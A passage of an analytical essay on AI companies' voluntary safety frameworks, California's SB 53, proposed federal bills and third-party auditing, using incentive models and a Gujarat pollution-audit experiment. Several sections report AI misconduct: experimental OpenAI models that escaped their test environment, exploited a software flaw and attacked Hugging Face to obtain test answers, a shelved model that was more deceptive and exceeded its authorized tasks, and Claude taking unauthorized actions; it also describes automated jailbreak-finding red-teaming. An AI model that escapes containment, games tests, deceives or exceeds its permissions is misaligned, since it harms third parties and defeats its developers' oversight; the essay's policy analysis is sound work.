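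A second reason was that declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has explained this reasoning at length. The evidence is often ambiguous enough for such an incentive to affect the decision. In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended.

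New Zealand's threat to dismiss its central bank governor had a similar weakness, because dismissal was too drastic for a small miss of the inflation target. One remedy is to shrink the penalty. The other is to let someone who would not lose by a pause decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic shrank the penalty and kept most of the judging for itself, arguing that no well-established organizations exist to do such reviews. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with reviewers would help create those organizations.

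Anthropic may find the new rules easier to apply to itself. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported on the eve of the company's flotation in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. A company about to sell shares had every reason to keep quiet about this, but by then activating the policy did not mean stopping.

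The third reason is that the policy was mostly useful inside the company. Karnofsky has written that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal of such policies. He hoped they would become a minimum for regulation if governments took AI risk seriously, and would be better than nothing if governments did not. Anthropic calls the policy a "forcing function" because it pushed many teams to finish safeguards by making them a condition for launching a model. This worked for ASL-3, which the company says it could implement at reasonable cost, but it feared it could not meet the higher levels alone. It cites, for example, a report by the research organization RAND that judged the strongest of RAND's five security levels "currently not possible."

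The simple test reproduces this pattern. Suppose Anthropic would lose 100 by pausing and 25 by rewriting the policy, of which 5 is effort and internal argument and 20 is the reaction of disappointed employees, customers and allies. If the safeguards for the next level cost 10, the company builds them. If those for the level after that cost 60, it rewrites the policy. Promising a pause twice as long would not have changed either decision.

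In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop if its safeguards weren't ready, and stopping was always possible. The strongest part of its defense, that no penalty can make a company do the impossible, therefore doesn't apply to that promise. The disagreement is about whether one company's pause would make the world safer, and Anthropic decided that it would not.

### The response

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. If it kept the promise, it would either honor it and fall behind, or invoke the escape clause and have a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They thought dropping the promise openly was better than either, and they value the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that the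 company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They would have liked it to promise a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level of ability.

If nobody had expected Anthropic to pause, dropping the promise would have harmed the public very little. But Williams and Freund also report that many people took the promise as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. The company gained from its reputation in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that rivals then became more interested in the same practice. Some of those recruits may have counted on the pause, which would make this a case of time inconsistency.

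The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed the policy since its early versions, responded to the rewrite by arguing that if Anthropic will drop a promise when it begins to constrain the company, people should discount its other promises too. In November 2026, an open statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The organizers cited the dropped pause and accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) named the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers want AI development to go faster, so the total does not measure how many people objected to dropping the pause.

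Williams and Freund also objected in March that if stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind everyone. Anthropic partly met this objection in November, when Amodei proposed legislation that would include compulsory testing and limits on how quickly companies may advance the most capable models. He still opposes a general pause.

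Until such laws exist, companies can only make promises that depend on what other companies do. But if two companies each promise to adopt strict safeguards once the other has them, both can keep their promises without ever adopting any. One company has to go first, and the 2023 policy was an attempt to do so.

### Grading the roadmap

Anthropic has replaced some of its old promises with a public roadmap of safety goals and target dates. It calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and says it will openly grade its own progress. The only penalty for missing a goal is embarrassment, so the roadmap can influence the company only if outsiders can tell when it has missed one.

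One of the more measurable goals concerned red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It also pays outsiders through bug bounties to find jailbreaks, which are ways around these safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in February 2026 the company set out to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants together. Anthropic would report whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs.

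Anthropic declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) describes comparing an automated attack system with the bounties the company had run between April and September. The comparison used the same eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 contests. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied with it in the other. Each result took the system one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

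This is unlikely to be luck. If the system and the best human had been equally good and the contests independent, the system would have had about a one in eight million chance of winning all 23 contests that had a winner. The contests were not independent, since a trick that gets past one classifier will often get past the next. But even if they amount to only eight separate trials, one for each question, the chance is 1 in 256.

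Anthropic wrote the goal, built the system, ran the bounties and decided that the result was good enough. Much depends on how it scored one jailbreak as better than another, and it has promised a fuller account without giving a date. The goal also referred to the collective ability of all participants, but the comparison used only the best entry for each question. A system that found one excellent hole each time would win every comparison, yet could miss most of the other holes that many bounty hunters may find. Anthropic has also not explained whether the system could draw on earlier bounty entries or on inside knowledge of the classifiers, which an outside attacker would not have.

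However, exaggerating success on this goal would be strange, because meeting it meant announcing that a machine can find serious weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards within two days.

Its other early goals had more mixed results.

| Goal | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | Met in April 2026. It then moved the first project's deadline from May 15 to September 30, and in October called the work "broadly achieved," although it had given less attention to physical security |
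| Write an internal report on data retention | Finished in March. It later decided against a follow-up goal |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Met in July, when it judged that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal |
| Outperform the bug bounties at finding jailbreaks | Met in October |
| Uphold Claude's constitution, which describes how its models should behave | Retired in October, with one part done less extensively than intended |

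Anthropic had written that it would try not to weaken goals simply because it couldn't meet them. The closest it has come to doing so involved its plan to check samples of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. It stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. That is a reasonable ground for stopping, but outsiders can't verify that the checks found nothing new.

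One advantage of the roadmap over the old safety levels is that readers can compare what Anthropic promised with what it did, because Anthropic archives the original wording of each goal and logs every change with a date. The old policy depended mainly on whether a model had crossed a threshold, and often even Anthropic could not tell.

### Rules that held and rules that gave way

The best evidence that these rules can bind comes from May 2025, when Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The company was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold for them, but acted as though it had. This was expensive, since a prototype of the classifiers used in the safeguards had increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24 percent, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers. Without the rule, a company in a close race might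 have waited for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

The safeguards also seem to work. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be reliably jailbroken for less than $300. All four companies have published safety frameworks, so a framework alone does not produce good safeguards. The result is more convincing than Anthropic's account of its own red-teaming because FAR.AI built none of the models and tested them all under identical conditions.

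In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, gave that explanation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. Stricter requirements are slowing releases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

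Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra when it was nearly finished was costly, so OpenAI's standards clearly had some force. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so ordinary commercial caution might have led to the same decision. A safety rule matters most when customers would like a model that endangers other people, and the Astra decision does little to predict what OpenAI would do in that case. A watchdog group has also accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in a complaint that relies on California's new law.

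The frameworks are weak as written. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve would have reached only 52 percent. Most companies had not specified what level of capability would make them pause development, so when, two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, few of its rivals had made a comparable one. The scores measure what companies wrote, and their actual practice could be better or worse.

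Escape clauses have also spread. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. Each of these clauses may be reasonable by itself, but together they mean that the least careful company could give all the others grounds to relax. By contrast, Anthropic promises in its current policy to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

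### What dropping the pause cost Anthropic

With no posted penalty left, the policy depends on the outside loss (*R*). The clearest loss so far is among Anthropic's old allies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. But this loss has not been quantified, and the critics object to much more than the missing pause.

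A loss of customers or recruits would be stronger evidence, but it is hard to isolate. Anthropic's models improved throughout 2026, and better models attract customers whatever the company has promised. Economists could estimate the cost of default to Argentina because its companies' shares traded daily as the court rulings came in. Anthropic was privately held when it dropped the pause in February 2026, so there was no daily share price from which to estimate the effect.

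Anthropic went public nine months later, on November 19. The offering raised about $81 billion, the largest on record, and the stock closed its first day up 17 percent, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale shows that dropping the pause had not shut Anthropic out of the capital markets, but not what the shares would have sold for if the promise had still been in force. Investors might have paid more for a company with a better reputation, or less for one that might have to stop selling its best products. If the second effect was larger, the market rewarded Anthropic for dropping the promise. The pause was mainly meant to protect people other than shareholders. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on them, so even a very accurate share price would leave most of it out.

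Anthropic has also paused work since it dropped its promise to do so. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported one case in September. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) also reported a training delay. This is close to what the 2023 policy had promised to do when safeguards fell behind.

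Supporters of the rewrite can reasonably point to these pauses as evidence that Anthropic never needed the promise. The pauses also complicate the argument that a company would lose too much by stopping alone, since Anthropic chose to hold back at least for a while. But Anthropic is no longer obliged to pause. Under the 2023 rule, a pause could end only once the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic now decides when a pause begins and ends, and it can end one because a rival has caught up.

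Anthropic's shares rose on the news of November 30, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may value caution, or they may have seen a model too powerful to release as a sign of strength. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks and was volatile. Fortune reported that it fell below the offer price within a week of the IPO and stood about 45 percent above it by December 4. One day's rise is weak evidence of how the market would treat a long pause.

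Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. That would be a harder test than November, when Anthropic could afford a pause unusually easily because it had sold about $81 billion of shares eleven days earlier.

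## California's law that fines AI companies for breaking their own rules

Since January 1, 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can sue developers that don't, but the companies still write the frameworks.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. Legislators then softened SB 53 in response to opponents, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee called the result "a very light-touch approach."

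### What a company must do

The strictest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting their affiliates. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

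A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies to them and how it uses outside evaluators. The law sets no standard for any of the ten. The Assembly committee explained that developers must say "whether and how" they manage the risks, so a company could apparently meet the requirement on outside evaluators by stating that it uses none.

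A company can also change its framework at any time without anyone's approval, even to make it weaker. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days." In the law's second month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented this.

A company has 30 days after changing its framework to publish and explain the change. Read literally, this might let it loosen a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that the old rule would have blocked, and explain the change a month later. The attorney general could argue that a company must comply with its published framework, so a change takes effect only once it is published. Even on that reading, the company would only have to post the new version before releasing the model. By contrast, when New Zealand widened its inflation target in 1996, the government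 and the central bank governor both had to sign the new agreement.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, from a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." The same maximum applies to failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident, and making a materially false or misleading statement about compliance. The law provides a defense for false statements made reasonably and in good faith but no matching defense for breaking a framework by honest mistake, although a court could treat the mistake as less severe.

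### Who holds each control

| Control | Who holds it under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The company, within a list of ten subjects. It must publish material changes and its reasons |
| Judging the breach | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| Holding what is forfeited | The company, until a court orders it to pay |
| Directing the enforcer | The attorney general, whom California's voters elect |
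| Keeping or shedding the identity | Largely out of the company's hands, because its affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million |

The main change is that a judge can now find that a company broke its promise and fine it. Before 2026, the company had the last word on whether it had kept its promise. The company keeps the money until it loses in court, but that matters much less than it did with coal mines, because a developer large enough to fall under these rules can usually pay $1 million.

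A company cannot avoid the law's full requirements by moving its models into a small subsidiary. But researchers who leave to found a new company could raise billions of dollars and train an equally powerful model. Until their sales grew large enough, they would only have to publish a short transparency report with each release and report serious incidents.

SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A company that cannot influence California's attorney general may be better able to influence Congress or a federal customer, and so avoid the law's penalties.

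The state also needs to find out about a breach. Large developers must regularly send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the full text for five years. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that the law bars retaliation against employees who report safety risks and gives successful whistleblowers their legal fees. But SB 53 does not let the state send its own testers into a company. With the audits gone, the state depends heavily on what companies write, what their employees report, and what outsiders notice by comparing a framework with a release.

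### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An outside group noticed a possible breach within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was the company's first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

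OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had stated this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It had also concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, though it concedes that it has no definitive way to measure this.

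The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release if they were unclear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode sponsored SB 53, so it has an interest in a strict reading.

If the case went to court, OpenAI would probably have to win on both the wording and the facts. Ambiguous wording helps a company defend its reading, but the company can still lose if the facts don't fit that reading. For example, if a judge had a 50 percent chance of accepting OpenAI's reading of the framework and a 70 percent chance of agreeing that the model lacked autonomy, and the two questions were independent, OpenAI would have only a 35 percent chance of winning.

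The judge would also have to decide whether the safety report explained the framework or changed it. If it changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified version and a justification. The law lets a company use a safety report as the transparency report required with each new model, but it has no similar provision for changes to the framework.

Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would remove much of the advantage of unclear wording. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act itself liberally to serve its purposes, but it has no rule for interpreting a company's framework.

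No judge has ruled on the dispute so far. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December, it had announced no case over the release. It may still be investigating, it may have found OpenAI's reading reasonable, or it may have decided that a fine of this size was not worth a long lawsuit. Outsiders can't tell which, and the Midas Project can't take its own reading to court because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

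### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, experimental models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED reports that the models found an unknown software flaw and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. According to OpenAI, the models were trying to get the answers to their test and inferred that Hugging Face had them.

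OpenAI may not have had to report this incident under SB 53. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and legislators had narrowed some of the other categories to cases of actual harm. A model's deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgment first. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California in August to strengthen it.

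Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on November 16. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other statutes, so the state could still use it to raise violations of SB 53.

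OpenAI's internal policies still matter to the case, because Bonta alleges that the company broke them while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. He also claims that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and that the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. If that is true, a duty to report incidents within 15 days of discovering them would not have helped much, since Hugging Face knew before OpenAI did.

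The older laws also allow stronger remedies. SB 53 allows only a fine, while Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, a court will write some of the rules that SB 53 left to the company. Fines for unfair competition are at most $2,500 per violation, but California courts have often counted violations by the number of people affected. Counted that way, the maximum fine for a practice that affected 400 people would equal SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

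The investigation shows how hard it is for the state to verify what a company tells it. Bonta writes that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents, and answered subpoenas with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), its spokesman described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and said the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the dispute.

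A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI in September. It could not use SB 53, so it sued under California's computer-crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group also relies on a new state law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm." OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

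### Thirteen minutes of revenue

OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the California law's maximum fine per violation, in about 13 minutes. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines for developers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater.

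| Maximum fine | Amount for OpenAI | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| One violation under the earlier draft | $10 million | 2.2 hours |
| Thirty violations of SB 53 | $30 million | 6.6 hours |
| EU AI Act, at 3 percent | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

The third row matters because SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. If a company sells a model without a required safeguard for a month, a court might count one violation or thirty. The smallest developer under the strictest rules has $500 million in annual revenue, so one violation would cost it about 17 hours of revenue.

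In the simple test, the fine has to outweigh the temptation (*g*). Suppose a safeguard would delay a new model by a week, and the model would add 1 percent to OpenAI's revenue. The delay would cost about $7.6 million in sales, so a single fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. OpenAI would keep its promise only if the outside loss (*R*) added at least $6.6 million to the fine. It might, because a court ruling that OpenAI had broken its safety rules could worry large customers and investors, and defending the case would take up lawyers' and executives' time. SB 53 may therefore deter companies mostly through the consequences of an official finding that they broke their rules.

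### Why let companies write the rules?

The best case for the design is that the state does not yet know what the rules should be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues, says that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may expose the public to serious harm if they wait for better evidence. The companies have most of the technical knowledge, so SB 53 leaves them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while the state checks their claims. Lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

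Some of the contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Still, the report calls SB 53 a first step and recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. Both changes would strengthen verification, which seems to be the weaker half of the bargain, judging by the fight over OpenAI's subpoenas.

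A more basic worry is that the law rewards vague promises. One company might promise to have an outside tester confirm, before each release, that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons, while another promises "appropriate safeguards." The public would probably prefer the first promise, but it gives the attorney general a simple test for a breach, whereas the second company can defend almost anything it does. The country in Schelling's example that agreed to stimulate exports "as much as possible" had the same advantage.

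Few companies would rewrite a framework just to avoid a $1 million fine. Their incentive to weaken it comes more from the subpoenas and headlines that a clear breach would bring. A larger fine would strengthen that incentive. If California adopted the European maximum and left companies free to write their own rules, OpenAI could be fined up to $1.2 billion, which would give it a strong reason to remove every promise that an outsider could check. A larger fine would therefore work best alongside minimum standards for what a framework must contain.

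The study that scored twelve companies' frameworks came out just before SB 53 took effect. Researchers could score the same companies again to see whether their promises have become less specific. The law might not fully explain any change, because Anthropic's rewrite also had causes that had little to do with California.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals that would go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

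| Control | FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator, in effect, through what it is willing to approve | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Judging the breach | The regulator, which could block a dangerous model | The regulator, before an advanced model's release | Government evaluators inside the companies |
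| Cost to the company | A blocked model | No release without approval | A blocked model, and liability for unintended actions that harm third parties |

Trahan's bill would leave companies to write most of their own safety rules, but it would let a regulator block a dangerous model even if the developer had followed its framework perfectly. A vague framework would therefore protect a developer less than it does under SB 53. Blocking a model also costs a company far more than a $1 million fine, and the company can't just pay and carry on.

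Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing a model, so government delay would keep the model off the market. When a regulator has to act to block a model, delay favors the company, as it has with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released months ago without any public ruling. Requiring approval would make the rule much harder to evade, but a slow or overcautious regulator could hold back useful and safe models, and the companies would be harmed by its mistakes.

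The SAFE AI draft, which has one Republican backer, would take the most control away from companies. On-site evaluators could notice problems that a company has not reported or does not know about, such as agents escaping from a test. Developers would also be liable for harm their models do to others, even if their safety frameworks never mentioned it. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

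All three would put the enforcer inside the executive branch. After the Supreme Court's June ruling on independent agencies, a president can fire most senior federal officials at will, and the head of a Commerce Department regulator would probably be one of them. A company that wanted a model approved, or a block lifted, could appeal to the White House.

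## Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

A regulator that cannot inspect every company itself can make companies hire outside auditors and send it the results. The company still chooses and pays the auditor who judges whether it has committed a breach. The most polluting plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have worked under a system like this since 1996. In 2009 a group of economists and the state's pollution board changed the system for a randomly chosen half of the plants in a large sample.

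### The Gujarat experiment

The old system had strict rules on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and a certificate renewed every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

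The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, 233 of them came under new rules, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, and nothing from the plant.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
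- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of these plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| Share of pollution readings | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants under the new rules |
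|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the recheck | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit (the difference) | 29% | 5% |

The false readings clustered just below the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors under the old system reported 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but rechecks found only 19 percent in that range. The new rules reduced this clustering but did not end it.

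Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules in the same year. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants the researchers had assigned to them, which could not fire them, than at plants that had chosen them. The difference was therefore not simply a result of better auditors signing up for the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Most of the drop came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits the board's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The estimate depends partly on a few comparison plants with extreme readings. When Duflo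 and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero.

In the simple test, an auditor affects the chance of detection, *q*. Under the old system, 44 percent of readings were over the limit but auditors reported only 15 percent as over, or about one violation in three. Under the new rules they reported about six in seven. The company in the earlier example gains 10 from a breach and loses 24 if caught. Its expected loss is 8 under the old detection rate, so it pollutes, and about 21 under the new one, so it doesn't.

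### Why the experiment cannot isolate who pays

The reform changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from plants no longer paying their auditors directly. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. They have weaker evidence about two parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors whose work had recently been rechecked at a plant under the old system became more accurate at other plants under that system.

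An example shows why random assignment and rechecking might depend on each other. An auditor promises to report what it finds. Suppose a plant chooses its auditor, and a bad report would lose the auditor 8 in future profit from that plant, while exposure for a false report would cost it 40. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, lying costs 4 on average and saves 8, so the auditor lies. Assigning auditors at random removes the 8, because the plant no longer decides who gets the work. Rechecking a quarter of the reports raises the expected cost of lying to 10. Either change would keep the auditor honest if the plant offered no bribe. A bribe of just over 4 would make lying profitable under random assignment alone, and one of just over 2 would do so under rechecking alone. With both in place, the plant would have to offer more than 10.

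The new rules did not change the share of plants that filed no audit, which was roughly three in ten in each group. They also left in place the pollution board's power to act on a bad report. In the year before the study, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. More honest audits might have done little if the board could not have penalized plants for bad results.

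### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. It followed several incidents in which models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company made four commitments:

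1. to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking into other systems;
2. to give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
4. to have an independent committee of its board receive the reports of all these people and make sure the problems get fixed.

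Trump called the accord "morally binding." The White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The posted penalty (*P*) is therefore zero, and a company that ignored its commitments would face only the losses that customers, investors or the government chose to impose. The signers said it might someday make sense to turn the four steps into law, but promised to take them either way, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

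The accord had no dates either until December 3, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
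| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Deadlines help because a missed one is much easier to notice than a weak control. But a company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also be in place a month before the standards they might check against. The last commitment is even looser, since the companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas," which still lacked a full definition in December, according to IT之家's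 *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

### What the companies still decide

The accord resembles the old system in Gujarat, and in some respects it is weaker.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new rules | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A common pool | Not stated, but the company does the hiring |
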